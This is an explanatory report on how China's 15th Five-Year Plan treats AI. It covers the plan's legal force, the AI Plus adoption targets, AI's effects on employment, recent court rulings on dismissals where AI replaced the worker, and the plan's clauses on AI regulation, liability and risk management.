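# AI governance and safety provisions in China's 15th Five-Year Plan

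## What is a Five-Year Plan, and what force does it have?

China's five-year plans set out the government's economic and social priorities. The newest, the Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan for National Economic and Social Development, covers 2026 to 2030. The National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, approved it on 12 March 2026. It mentions artificial intelligence (AI) more than 50 times, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026). The plan promotes AI Plus, a government programme to use AI in industry, science, consumption and public services. It also calls for better AI laws and ethics rules, stronger registration and security assessment, and risk management throughout an AI system's life.

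The Communist Party borrowed the format from the Soviet Union and adopted its first plan in 1953. Early plans fixed quantities and gave priority to heavy industry. The China scholar Peter Harris (2026), in *Plenums and Plans in China*, describes how the plans loosened after market reforms began in 1979. In 2003 the planning commission, modeled on the Soviet agency Gosplan, became the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) and gave up some of the stricter forms of planning. In 2006 the government changed the Chinese word for "plan" in the title from *jihua* to *guihua*, which has a broader sense of strategic guidance. English uses "plan" for both, so readers of translations can easily think the current document is closer to the Soviet original than it is.

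### How the Party and the state made the plan

The Party settles the direction before the legislature sees a draft. Harris traces the process to July 2024, when the Party's Central Committee, a body of about two hundred members, passed a resolution on economic and social priorities. From January to October 2025, a working group under the Party leader, Xi Jinping, ran consultations. By Xi's account, the group sent six research teams to the provinces, drew on 35 research projects in Beijing, and condensed more than a million comments into about 1,500 suggestions.

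The Central Committee adopted the Party Recommendations on 23 October 2025. The official English translation uses that title, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published its own annotated version of the same document as *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party*.

The State Council, China's cabinet, then turned the Recommendations into a longer, more detailed outline, with the NDRC leading the drafting. The State Council submitted the draft to the NPC on 5 March 2026, as LexisNexis reported in *China Unveils 20 Major Targets in the Draft Outline* (2026). A week later the delegates approved it by 2,758 votes to one, with two abstentions, according to Changhao Wei (2026), who runs the website NPC Observer. The state news agency Xinhua published the full text on 13 March.

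Such a vote is normal. The NPC has never voted down an item on the agenda of its annual session, as the legal scholar Jamie Horsley points out in Czin and Pearson's *What to look out for at this year's meeting of China's legislature*, a collection of short commentaries. She adds that the legislature does its real work year-round in its committees and its Standing Committee (NPCSC), which passes most laws. Harris compares the final plan with the Recommendations and finds that it adds detail but keeps to their main topics. The October 2025 Recommendations are therefore the first place to look for when China's leadership chose a given position on AI, and the March 2026 plan is the place to look for the details.

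### Whom the plan binds

According to its preamble, the plan sets out the state's strategic aims and the government's main tasks, and offers "guidance and regulation for the conduct of social actors". The quotation is from *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*, an English translation by EUCLERA, a technical-assistance project on Chinese legal reform. The phrase about regulating conduct sounds like law and might concern a company's lawyer.

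A development planning law now settles most of this question. The NPC adopted it on the day it approved the plan, and it took effect at once. According to NPC Observer's *NPC 2026* (2026), it is the first Chinese statute on how the state drafts, approves and carries out five-year plans. Much of it codifies existing practice, including a 2018 joint opinion by the Party and the State Council. Article 4 repeats the preamble's description of what a plan does almost word for word. Article 35, the only article on liability, applies to state personnel who abuse their power, neglect their duties or bend the rules for private ends. The law imposes no duties or penalties on companies.

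The drafting history supports the same conclusion. *Law on National Development Plans* (Wei, 2026) compares the final text with three earlier drafts. The first two drafts referred to guiding and regulating the conduct of "business entities", while the final text uses the broader term "social actors". The drafters expanded the group that a plan is supposed to guide but gave its members no new obligations. A company would not break the law merely by ignoring the plan's AI passages.

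By contrast, every region and government department has to make its own arrangements for carrying out the plan (Article 22). Their policies have to conform to the plan's direction for industry and regional development (Article 26), and central government money goes first to the tasks and projects that the plan names (Article 27). Superiors also use how well a region or department has carried out the plan as an "important reference" when judging its performance (Article 34). These provisions give regulators a reason to produce AI rules but don't specify what the rules should contain.

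### Binding and indicative targets

The plan contains 20 headline indicators. Eight are binding, meaning the government commits to reaching them. The other 12 are indicative ("anticipatory" in the English translation). The government expects to reach these, largely through the market, and helps by creating favourable conditions.

The binding eight cover:

- average years of schooling
- carbon emissions per unit of GDP
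- the share of non-fossil energy
- fine-particle air pollution
- surface water quality
- forest cover
- grain production capacity
- energy production capacity

No indicator of either kind concerns AI or its safety. The closest is an indicative measure of size, the share of GDP that comes from the core industries of the digital economy, which the plan expects to rise from 10.5 percent in 2024 to 12.5 percent in 2030. The indicators under the heading "Security and Safeguards" cover only grain and energy.

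The plan's indicators help shape the performance targets of officials and Party cadres at central and local level, according to MERICS, a German research institute on China. The consultancy China Policy, citing the Party journal *Qiushi*, reports that the state enforces binding goals with strict accountability. A local leader can therefore be marked down for dirty air, because there is a national target for air quality. The plan has no such target for AI safety, so any pressure on officials over unsafe AI has to come from elsewhere.

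Harris notes that many of the 20 targets are loose or easy to reach, so they should not be given too much weight. The plan expects life expectancy to rise from 79.25 to 80 years, for example, and sets no figure for GDP growth beyond "a reasonable range". Most of the plan consists of tasks without numbers, which the last chapter also sorts into two groups. For tasks in public services, environmental protection and "security safeguards", the government is to assign responsibility to particular bodies. For tasks in industrial development, it is to create a helpful policy and legal environment. The chapter does not mention AI by name, and AI tasks could fall into either group, depending on whether they aim to spread the technology or control it. Their treatment therefore depends largely on how the NDRC and the ministries divide up the work.

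### How a sentence in the plan becomes a duty

The plan's chapter on emerging industries, for example, includes a promise to advance legislation on intelligent driving. A carmaker cannot breach this promise, because it creates no obligations for carmakers until officials have implemented it through several levels of further documents.

MERICS describes the national outline as an "apex plan" under which each ministry, province and city writes its own five-year plan. The State Council also breaks the main indicators into yearly targets in an annual plan, which it submits to the NPC for approval. The NPCSC's legislative plans list the bills it means to take up. When AI appeared in the current five-year list, NPC Observer (2023) cautioned that listing gives a bill priority but does not guarantee that it will pass.

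Duties for companies begin with the binding instruments, which stand in a fixed order of rank.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Force for a company |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year plan | The State Council drafts it and the NPC approves it | None directly |
| Law | The NPC or the NPCSC | Binding |
| Administrative regulation | The State Council | Binding, but may not conflict with a law |
| Departmental rule | One or more ministries or agencies | Binding, but may not conflict with a law or a State Council regulation |
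| Technical standard | Standards bodies, usually under a ministry or agency | Advisory, unless it is a mandatory national standard or a binding rule makes it compulsory |

Lower-ranking rules and policy documents make up most of the system. According to NPC Observer, environmental protection, an older field than AI, has over 30 statutes, more than 100 State Council regulations and many more ministerial rules and policy documents. Ministries can often issue departmental rules under existing laws, and China has regulated generative AI largely in this way. But only the national legislature can legislate on some matters, including court procedure, so a ministry could not change the procedure for suing over harm from an AI system.

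The NPCSC enforces the ranking through a procedure called "recording and review", in which citizens can ask it to examine lower rules that conflict with higher ones. Wei (2026) reports that they submitted a record 6,705 requests in 2025. One case is relevant to AI because much of the detail of AI testing is in technical standards. A Chongqing regulation required rail operators to put up signs "in accordance with" municipal standards. Citizens objected that local standards can only be advisory. The NPCSC's legal staff agreed that the clause could be read as making the standards compulsory, and recommended that the city interpret it otherwise. Wei thinks a legislature may make one named version of a standard compulsory, but may not give agencies open-ended power by adopting all their future standards in advance.

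So an advisory standard can gain force when a binding rule refers to it, and companies have to read the two together. That is harder when the standard's text is unavailable. CSET's *Translation Snapshot* of Chinese generative AI safety standards found that the standards body often waited months to publish the full text of new ones. CSET was also unsure how far Chinese companies would follow the standards in their rush to release new models.

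### Which bodies handle AI

China divides responsibility for AI among several bodies. The NDRC, the state planning ministry, leads on the plan and on AI Plus. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of online services and generative AI, and China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes it as having taken the lead on AI controls and standards. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees manufacturing, telecommunications and software, while the Ministry of Science and Technology handles research policy. The State Council issues administrative regulations and submits draft laws, which the NPCSC passes.

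Because so many bodies are involved, two or three of them may issue rules based on a single phrase in the plan, or none may if each waits for another to act. China Policy's *Two Sessions* (2026), an analysis of the development planning law, says that the procedures for settling conflicts between departments are still incomplete.

### How the state evaluates a plan, and how far plans shape policy

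The development planning law requires continuous monitoring, a mid-term evaluation and a final one. The State Council carries them out, with the NDRC and other departments doing the detailed work. The mid-term report goes to the NPCSC, probably in 2028, so no formal evaluation of the AI provisions is due yet. The final report goes to the full NPC together with the draft of the next plan. The NPCSC must approve any changes to the plan that the State Council proposes as a result of an evaluation.

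At each of these points, the Party leadership must consent first. Before the law passed, Wei argued in Czin and Pearson's collection that this would weaken oversight, because reports the Party has already vetted may keep only the diagnoses it likes. The final text kept the requirement and softened a related one on publication. Earlier drafts required the State Council and the legislature to publish the mid-term report and the lawmakers' comments on it. The adopted version requires them to do so "in an appropriate manner", which leaves room to publish little.

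Opinions differ on how much the law changes. China Policy sees real centralisation, because local governments and ministries lose much of their freedom to adjust plans as they go, and officials who fail to carry out a plan now face legal penalties. But it says the standards for holding them to account are still too vague to be effective. Harris is more sceptical of plans in general. He thinks the five-year plan has changed from an instruction manual into something more like a handbook for Party cadres, and that it "scarcely deserves the name 'blueprint'". He argues that planning has a smaller role because market forces and private firms now lead much of China's development. He calls the 15th plan "a partial guide", useful for predicting some policies and not others, and at best a vehicle for the longer-term intentions of Xi and his colleagues.

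The two views are compatible, since a plan can bind officials more tightly and still predict outcomes badly. Harris draws most of his evidence from housing, local debt and consumption, where the plan leaves out awkward problems. He counts self-reliance in AI among the intentions the plan does convey. This suggests that a passage on AI governance in the plan is good evidence that ministries will work on the subject, but weak evidence of what the resulting rules will contain or when they will arrive.

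### One word for safety and security

The plan is also hard to interpret in English because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and translators have to choose one. The English version translates *anquan* as "security" in Part Fourteen, on the "national security system", and as "safety" in Chapter 53 of that part, on "public safety governance".

In writing about AI, the choice between "safety" and "security" can change what a sentence appears to be about. Sixth Tone, an English-language news outlet in Shanghai, explains that AI safety is about human control over AI, while AI security covers areas such as cybersecurity and "content security", which in China includes keeping politically forbidden material out of a system's answers. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that the ambiguity makes Chinese debates about catastrophic risk harder to interpret. China Media Project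 argues that key parts of what the Chinese state means by AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies.

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean "security" or "safety", so an *anquan* assessment of a chatbot can correctly be translated as either a "security assessment" or a "safety assessment". The first may make an English reader think of hackers and censors, and the second of dangerous capabilities. Nearby references to content, data, networks or loss of control usually help clarify the meaning. Without them, the term may cover all of these, and choosing one English word hides the ambiguity in the Chinese.

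## What does the plan want AI to do, and how does it treat jobs at risk?

Most of the plan's AI passages are about using the technology to raise productivity. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, from the newsletter aisafetychina (2026), contrasts this with the 14th plan, for 2021 to 2025, which presented AI mainly as a field of frontier research. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counted only six mentions of AI in the earlier plan. His comments appear in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a Stanford collection of expert views on the new plan's technology policy.

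Chapter 12 covers the computing power, algorithms and data that AI needs, and Chapter 13 covers where China should use it. These chapters mention employment in a few phrases, and Chapter 41 discusses it more fully.

### Computing power, algorithms and data

US export controls limit China's access to the most advanced chips, and much of the plan's section on computing power makes sense as a response to them. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argues in DigiChina's collection that planners want to make fuller use of the hardware China already has. A national network is to pool computing power and send computing tasks to data centres with spare capacity. Central planners are to regain control over where local governments build data centres, after many built them without checking demand or the electricity supply. Companies are to move from their own servers to large public clouds.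 Schaefer cites an estimate from a state-backed think tank that China's cloud utilisation rate is about 28 percent, compared with roughly 60 percent in the United States.

The plan also calls for feasibility studies of "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, government purchases of computing services and lower costs for small firms. Another goal is a hardware and software ecosystem that does not depend on foreign suppliers. Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management thinks this wording matters because it authorises subsidies and purchasing rules that make Chinese hardware the cheapest choice. The finance ministry has proposed a 20 percent discount for domestic products when officials compare bids, and energy subsidies have reportedly halved power costs for some data centres that use Chinese AI processors. Sun notes that the developer Zhipu AI adapted its models to Chinese chips before the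 plan was final.

On algorithms, the plan calls for more efficient ways to train and run models. It names multimodal AI (which handles images and sound as well as text), AI agents (which carry out multi-step tasks), embodied intelligence (AI in robots and other machines) and swarm intelligence. It also calls for developing general-purpose and industry-specific language models side by side, and for a "comprehensive system for evaluating model capabilities". This system appears to be meant for improving models rather than for safety, since the State Council's 2025 AI Plus policy uses nearly the same phrase and gives that purpose.

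The data section proposes a national ledger of data resources and high-quality datasets for energy, transport, manufacturing, education, healthcare and finance. It also promises a regulatory framework for the responsible use of AI training data, but does not specify which uses the framework would permit.

### Does "general AI" mean AGI?

The algorithms section calls for "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", in EUCLERA's translation. The clause is short but has attracted attention, and specialists disagree about whether the Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, means artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually refers to AI that matches human ability across most intellectual tasks.

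Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute reads the Chinese term as AGI. Johanna Costigan, a writer who co-edited DigiChina's collection, translates it as "general-purpose" AI. She takes "general" to describe the tool's range of uses, whereas American definitions of AGI stress human-like intelligence. aisafetychina uses "AGI" but warns that the Chinese term need not have the same connotations as the English one. It says the clause is the term's first appearance in a major national policy document since a brief mention at a Politburo study session in 2023.

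The surrounding text gives some support to Triolo. General-purpose language models already exist, and the plan's next sentence calls for more of them. It would be odd to ask researchers to explore pathways to something companies already sell, so the clause probably refers to a more capable system. However, the clause does not require such a system to match human intelligence, and Costigan's translation leaves that open.

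The dispute has limited importance for policy because the clause has no date, budget or indicator. Costigan notes that the Government Work Report, which sets the agenda for 2026 alone, does not mention AGI, and she infers that officials see it as a longer-term goal. Companies may pursue AGI, and the head of the AI company DeepSeek has said publicly that he wants to build it, but officials have told the industry as a whole to concentrate on applications.

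### The six AI Plus fields

Chapter 13 calls for AI throughout the economy, public services and government. Box 10 sorts the work into six fields.

| Field | Examples in the plan |
|---|---|
| Science and technology | Language models for scientific research; joint work with quantum technology and the life sciences |
| Industry | Forecasting the output of renewable power; crop and livestock breeding |
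| Consumption | AI phones and computers; apps for efficiency or companionship |
| Public well-being | AI tutors and teaching assistants; help with diagnosis in local clinics |
| Governance | Workplace safety inspection; disaster prevention; public security |
| Global cooperation | A World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO); shared technical standards |

The examples range from familiar uses of AI that already work, such as help with diagnosis, to ones that barely exist, such as the governance entry's proposed system of "natural persons, digital persons, and intelligent robots". The plan is more cautious about government than about most other settings. It says officials should introduce large language models into government work "in a safe, prudent, and orderly manner".

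By November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director in the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, had told a press conference that AI Plus would first target work that is dangerous, dirty, tiring, complicated or difficult. His examples were mining, work at height and emergency rescue, as 第一财经's *国家发改委：健全“人工智能+”政策体系，细化落实重点行业实施方案* (2026) reported. He said the government would also keep building national pilot bases for manufacturing, energy, transport and medicine, which supply computing power, models and data to firms with similar problems. He promised detailed plans for key industries and a guide to classifying AI uses.

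### What the 70 and 90 percent targets count

The six fields come from the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (August 2025), usually called the AI Plus Opinions, which came out seven months before the legislature approved the plan. Much of the plan's wording on AI is nearly identical to that of the Opinions, as aisafetychina observes. The Opinions also included the governance system of people, digital humans and robots.

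The Opinions set numerical targets that the plan's AI chapters lack. The adoption rate of "new generation smart terminal devices and intelligent agents" is to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. By 2035, China is to have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society".

These percentages refer to products, not to the share of companies, workers or industries that use AI. The Opinions' examples of smart terminals include AI phones and computers, internet-connected cars, robots, smart home appliances and wearable devices. Intelligent agents are software, so the target combines hardware and software in one figure. The Chinese original, 国务院 (2025), adds *deng* ("and the like") after smart terminals and intelligent agents, so the list is open-ended.

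The Chinese text uses the same term, *yingyong pujilü*, for both the 2027 and 2030 targets. The English translation renders it as "penetration rate" for 2027 and "adoption rate" for 2030, which might suggest that officials will measure two different things.

The targets have no stated denominator. Officials could count the share of people who own at least one such device, the share of devices in use that have AI functions, or the share of organisations that use agents. These measures could give very different results, since phone makers could raise the first by adding AI features to new models even if few factories or hospitals changed how they worked. Until the government publishes a method, outsiders cannot check whether China has met the targets.

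The five-year plan does not repeat either figure in its headline indicators, its chapters on AI development and use, or Box 10. A report that presents 90 percent as one of the plan's AI targets has therefore mixed up two documents. The Chongqing city government's AI plan for 2026 to 2030, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划* (重庆市人民政府, 2026), sets the same target of more than 90 percent by 2030. It also expects the core industries of the city's intelligent economy to exceed 250 billion yuan. Local officials may thus feel pressure to meet the 90 percent target even though it is not in the national plan.

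Two figures of 10 trillion yuan are also easy to confuse. In March 2026, NDRC head Zheng Shanjie cited a projection that AI-related industry output would exceed 10 trillion yuan by 2030, according to aisafetychina. In November, another NDRC official, Ren Zhongbao, said that the output of "emerging pillar industries" should double to more than 10 trillion yuan by the end of the plan period. *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？* (周, 2026) reported the second figure from the press conference where Wang spoke.

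The amount, the date and the agency are the same, but the categories differ. Emerging pillar industries are new sectors that the government hopes will become mainstays of the economy, and the plan does not limit them to AI. A company that makes intelligent robots could fall into both, so adding the two figures would count some output twice. Both figures are forecasts of size, not measures of how widely people use AI.

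### What the plan says about jobs

The plan's opening chapter acknowledges "considerable pressure" on employment, and the government wants to keep surveyed urban unemployment below 5.5 percent. If AI Plus succeeds, some employers will need fewer workers, which the plan addresses in several places.

Chapter 41 says the government will respond "in a holistic way" to the effects of AI and other new technologies on employment. It also commits the government to a better mechanism for evaluating how major policies and projects affect jobs, better early warning of unemployment, and action against unlawful dismissals. Box 18, in the same chapter, adds a mechanism for surveying AI's impact on employment and support to help people keep their jobs, train for new ones and find work.

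The plan is more specific about training than about dismissal. Employment assistance and unemployment insurance funds are to pay for training, with subsidies going directly to companies and trainees. Unemployed people in priority groups will be able to apply for the subsidies themselves. Chapter 13 also calls for strengthening AI's potential to create jobs. Box 10 suggests using robots where workers are scarce or conditions are dangerous, which would displace fewer people than automating popular jobs.

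None of these clauses says when an employer may replace staff with software. The plan leaves that to later policy.

### The promised policy on AI and employment

On 27 January 2026 the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security announced that it would release a document on AI's impact on jobs, according to Xinhua's *China to unveil policy to address AI's impact on jobs* (2026). China Policy's *Two Sessions delegate proposes AI employment impact assessments* traces the idea to the October 2025 meeting of the Party's Central Committee, which asked for better assessment of how new technology affects employment. At the legislature's session in March, the deputy Ma Yide proposed assessing the effect of AI applications in particular.

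Two related documents came first. In June the State Council issued a plan for its "employment-first" strategy from 2026 to 2030. Lexis China's *State Council Issues the Plan for Implementing the Employment-first Strategy* lists nine main tasks, the last of which covers monitoring, early warning and responses to risk. Huang's *China unveils 'employment-first' plan that includes developing new AI-related jobs* reports that the plan also aims to use AI to create jobs while keeping employment stable in labour-intensive industries. In July four government bodies, including the human resources ministry and the NDRC, called for faster work on a system to assess AI's effect on employment. They also wanted to steer resources for innovation towards areas likely to create many jobs, according to 界面新闻's *人社部：加快建立人工智能就业影响评估体系* (2026). The AI Plus Opinions already included that aim.

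The dedicated document appeared on 23 October 2026. The General Office of the State Council, a higher-level body than the January announcement had suggested, issued it to all provincial governments and central ministries (国务院办公厅, 2026). Several of its 18 measures go well beyond the plan.

Under the most direct measure, officials should give priority to AI in jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill. In labour-intensive industries, they should be careful about the scope, intensity and speed of its introduction, and reduce the shock to workers as far as possible. The document also encourages companies to try out an "unemployment buffer period", in which a company introducing AI on a large scale would tell affected workers in advance and help them move to other work. It does not specify how long the period should last or who would pay workers during it.

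A second measure creates an employment risk assessment. When an AI project concerns market access and could cause a large shock to employment, reviewers are to assess the risk to jobs alongside the project. For other AI projects, authorities are to assess this risk as circumstances warrant. If an assessment finds a serious risk, government departments must arrange support for people changing jobs, but the document does not say that reviewers should reject the project.

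Other measures support people who lose work. Displaced workers who qualify are to get career advice, training and job referrals, and those with unemployment insurance are to receive their benefits in full and on time. Authorities are to add AI to their existing system for preventing mass unemployment, draw up contingency plans and run a special survey on AI and employment. The document also covers workers whom algorithms manage or screen, calling for action against discrimination, fake job advertisements and invasions of privacy that result from the misuse of algorithms.

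To create jobs, the document encourages eastern China to build core AI industries, and central and western regions to take on work such as data labelling and device manufacturing. It also calls for new official occupations, including the AI trainer. In November, 周 reported, Wang similarly promised to add model trainers and data labellers to the national classification of occupations. He also said the government would adapt social security to changes in how people work. That would matter most to people without a regular employer. The October document proposes bringing more of them into pension insurance and expanding trials of injury cover.

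Zhang Jie, an economist at Renmin University, told 北京日报 (*防范对劳动力市场产生短期巨大冲击*, 2026) that the document aims to prevent a huge short-term shock to the labour market. He says the internet's main value was connecting people, while AI's distinctive strength is replacing them. He argues that workers can move between industries and learn new skills if change comes gradually. He thinks China can manage the transition and sees no need to exaggerate the anxiety about it.

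Zhang's argument depends on the pace of change, but the document gives officials little control over it. It calls on companies to explore buffer periods but sets no penalty for those that refuse. The AI Plus Opinions still call for adoption above 90 percent by 2030. A local government can meet both aims if it starts with mines and short-staffed clinics, but the choice is harder where the biggest savings are in call centres or offices with many employees.

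### Can an employer dismiss a worker because AI does the job?

Employees' strongest protection comes from the Labour Contract Law, which predates the plan and restricts dismissal. In 2026, several Chinese courts published decisions applying it to jobs that employers had automated.

The best-known case comes from Hangzhou. According to Daily FT's *Chinese Court rules firms can't lay off workers because of AI* (2026), a man whom the court named only as Zhou joined a technology company in November 2022 as a quality assurance supervisor on 25,000 yuan a month. He checked large language models' answers and filtered out sensitive content. The company later automated this work with language models, tried to move him to a lower-level job and then dismissed him.

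The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld a lower court's ruling that the dismissal was unlawful. It reasoned that the company was not downsizing or in financial difficulty, and that automation had not made it "impossible to continue the employment contract", as quoted in OPB's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026). In a separate statement reported by Fortune (2026), the court said that companies may not unilaterally dismiss staff or cut their pay because of technological progress. Zhou received about 260,000 yuan after a dispute that lasted more than a year, according to 天津广播's *以AI替代为由优化员工合法吗* (2026).

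The legal argument turns on Article 40(3) of the Labour Contract Law. It lets an employer end a contract with 30 days' written notice, or an extra month's pay instead, if three things are true:

1. The objective circumstances on which the parties based the contract have changed in a major way.
2. The change has made it impossible to perform the contract.
3. The employer has negotiated with the worker, and they have failed to agree on changes to the contract.

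Employers argue that AI is such a change. Judges have generally replied that buying software is a business decision. Caixin Global (2026) describes a Beijing case in which an employer replaced the manual data work of an employee named Liu with AI. The decision treated this as a deliberate and foreseeable choice by the company and awarded Liu compensation.

A Guangzhou judge has explained the test in more detail. *岗位被AI取代”不是违法解雇的挡箭牌！广州法院判了* (赵, 陈 and 张, 2026) reports the case of Wei, a graphic designer whose employer abolished the post after more than three years. The company said AI could do the work, and it created new posts for designers who handle whole projects. It discussed severance pay with Wei but could not prove it had offered Wei one of the new posts. Two courts found the dismissal unlawful.

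Judge Chen Shiyuan said that whether AI counts as a major change depends on the industry and the job. Typical examples of a major change are a company's relocation or merger. To qualify, replacement by AI would have to be irresistible, unforeseeable and beyond the employer's reasonable control. To show that the contract had become impossible to perform, the employer would also have to prove that the job's function had disappeared for good and that neither training nor a transfer could keep the worker employed.

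The company's own defence damaged its case. It claimed to have offered Wei a different design job, which implied that it still needed designers.

A ruling from the city of Yantai shows that courts also examine whether the negotiation was genuine. 水母网's *借口岗位被智能系统替代辞退员工* (2026) describes a company that introduced an intelligent finance system and then dismissed a cashier, Kang, who had worked there since 2015. The court found that the company's documents recorded its decision but did not prove that the new system had made the post unnecessary. Other people in the finance department were still working normally. The company had judged Kang unsuitable for its vacancies before negotiating, and said during the talks that it would not pursue a transfer. Its trade union had objected to the dismissal in writing.

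The usual remedy in these cases is money. Under Article 87, an employer that dismisses someone unlawfully owes twice the normal statutory severance, so one that has already paid the normal amount owes roughly the same again. Wei's employer had paid about 33,000 yuan in severance and had to pay about 35,000 more, while Kang's had to add 78,000. A company that expects large savings from AI could decide to accept that cost. By making careless dismissal more expensive, though, the rulings give employers a financial reason to offer the retraining and transfers that the October document only encourages.

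Judge Chen's test leaves some room for a lawful dismissal, but national policy may be narrowing it. An employer that signs a contract now would struggle to argue that AI was unforeseeable, because the State Council has published adoption targets up to 2030. An employer with a contract from 2015 has a better argument, but it would still have to show that the job had really disappeared and that it had tried to find the worker another one. Other courts could take a different view, since China has no general system of binding precedent.

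## What does the plan say about AI governance and safety?

Most of the plan's provisions on governing AI are in Chapter 14, after the two chapters on developing and using it. The chapter opens by calling for both development and regulation, and sets the goal of a beneficial, safe and fair environment. Section 1 covers data, including who owns it and how companies may trade it. Section 2 covers regulation in five sentences, about 250 characters of the official Chinese text. Section 3 covers international cooperation.

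Several clauses elsewhere in the plan also relate to AI safety, but the chapters on national security, public safety and the rule of law do not mention AI by name.

Because the plan creates no duties for companies, these clauses work mainly as instructions to officials. The verb in each clause gives some idea of how settled the leadership's position on that topic is.

### What the verbs mean

Chinese policy documents reuse a small set of verbs. No law defines these verbs, so ranking them by strength requires interpretation, but the plan uses them consistently enough that they can be compared.

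*Wanshan* ("improve") and *jianquan* ("make sound" or "make complete") usually apply to something that already exists, at least in part. Drafters use *jianli* ("establish") to commit to creating something new. They can weaken that commitment by putting another verb before *jianli*, as in *tuidong jianli* ("push to establish") and *tansuo jianli* ("explore establishing"). The latter leaves open whether the thing will exist by 2030.

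The plan says the government will "establish" a system for the reasonable use of training data and a mechanism for surveying AI's effect on employment. The government will only "push to establish" risk management over an AI system's life, and "explore establishing" rules on who is responsible for what. If these verbs reflect how firm each commitment is, the plan commits more firmly to measuring AI's effect on jobs than to deciding who is responsible for harm caused by AI.

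| Subject | Key Chinese term | Verb | What the verb suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation of new technologies and business forms | 安全监管框架 (*anquan jianguan kuangjia*) | *jianquan*, make sound | Complete what exists |
| Sorting uses of technology into tiers | 分级管理 (*fenji guanli*) | *goujian*, build | Create something new |
| AI laws, policies, application norms and ethics guidelines | 法律法规、政策制度、应用规范、伦理准则 | *wanshan*, improve | Add to or revise what exists |
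| Algorithm registration, transparency management and security assessment | 算法备案、透明度管理、安全评估 | *jianquan*, make sound | Complete what exists |
| Rights in AI outputs, and the responsibilities of developers, operators and users | 权利归属、权责认定 (*quanli guishu*, *quanze rending*) | *tansuo jianli*, explore establishing | Study, with no promised result |
| Full-lifecycle risk management | 全生命周期风险管理 (*quan shengming zhouqi fengxian guanli*) | *tuidong jianli*, push to establish | Work towards something new |
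| Monitoring, early warning and emergency response | 安全监测、风险预警、应急响应 | *jianquan*, make sound | Complete what exists |
| Data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches | 数据滥用、深度伪造、泄露隐私 | *yifa daji*, crack down according to law | Enforce the law |

The published English translation loses much of this. It uses "improve" for both *wanshan* and *jianquan*, but elsewhere in the same section it translates *jianquan* as "strengthen". For full-lifecycle risk management, it uses "advance" and omits "establish", so an English reader could conclude that China already has such a system and plans to develop it further.

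### Laws, norms and tiers

Section 2 begins with new technologies in general, calling for a sound regulatory framework, a mechanism for developing and adjusting technical standards, and "tiered management" of how people apply technology. Tiered management normally means stricter rules for riskier uses, so a program that writes advertisements would face different requirements from one that reads X-rays. The plan does not specify how many tiers there should be or how products would be assigned to them. The same sentence promotes governance by many parties, which in Chinese policy usually means that companies, industry associations and the public take part alongside the state.

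The section then lists four kinds of AI rule to improve. "Laws and regulations" bind companies directly. "Policies and systems" is the broadest item and could include almost any official arrangement. "Application norms" are rules for using AI in a particular setting, such as a school or a bank. "Ethics guidelines" set out principles for research and use. Much of the list beyond laws and regulations could be advisory, so ministries could do a lot under this clause without creating any enforceable duties.

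The clause does not promise a general AI law either. For AI as a whole, the plan calls only for improving laws and regulations "in the field", which officials could do through one comprehensive statute or a series of amendments to existing ones. Other chapters name the instrument. Chapter 17 calls for a regulation on building a unified national market, Chapter 37 for faster legislation on childcare, and Chapter 5 for legislation on intelligent driving, biomedicine and the low-altitude economy (drones and other low-flying aircraft).

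### Registration, transparency and assessment

The next clause covers algorithm registration (*suanfa bei'an*), transparency management (*toumingdu guanli*) and security assessment (*anquan pinggu*). *Bei'an* means putting something on file, so some translators prefer "algorithm filing". China already registers algorithms and assesses services that can influence the public, and the verb *jianquan* implies that officials will build on those procedures. Companies cannot tell from the clause whether the procedures will cover more services, set harder tests or only improve the paperwork.

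Transparency management is the least clear of the three. It could mean telling people that they are talking to a machine, labelling generated pictures, or showing a regulator how a developer trained its model. Telling people they are talking to a machine takes a line of text on a screen, while showing a regulator how a model was trained could expose trade secrets.

The Chinese list ends with *deng* ("and the like"), which the English translation omits. Officials could therefore add procedures under the same clause.

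The translator also used both "safety" and "security" for *anquan*. The section has a "safety regulatory framework", then "security assessment" and "security monitoring", the last of which aisafetychina translates as "safety monitoring". An argument that the plan treats assessment as a security matter and regulation as a safety matter would depend on the translator's word choices.

### Rights in outputs and responsibility for harm

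The plan mentions two legal problems in a single clause, which uses the weakest verb in the section. One is who holds the rights to material that AI generates. If a designer types a prompt and a model produces a poster, the designer, the model's developer and the company that runs the service might each claim to own it, and possibly nobody does.

The other problem is how to divide rights and responsibilities among developers, operators and users. The English translation uses "rights and liabilities", but the Chinese word *quanze* is broader than legal liability. It can cover duties before anything goes wrong, such as testing a model or keeping records, as well as paying compensation afterwards.

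The three roles are clear in simple cases but can overlap. Suppose a hospital buys a general-purpose model, adjusts it with its own patient records and gives it to doctors. The hospital is a user to the developer and an operator to the doctors, and it has also done some development by changing the model. The plan does not define the roles, so it is unclear who would be responsible if the system missed a tumour. Patients, who are the most exposed to such an error, may fall into none of the three groups.

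*Tansuo jianli* is the usual verb for matters the leadership has not settled. The plan also uses it for a certification system for products aimed at older people and for a single national system of population management. A developer can infer that officials regard AI liability as an open problem, but not that they will solve it by 2030.

### Risk management over the full life cycle

The plan's most ambitious passage on safety is the promise to push for a full-lifecycle risk management system for AI. The same sentence calls for a sound system of risk prevention and control that covers monitoring, early warning and emergency response. These provisions extend official attention beyond a product's launch, because monitoring and emergency response only make sense for systems that people are already using.

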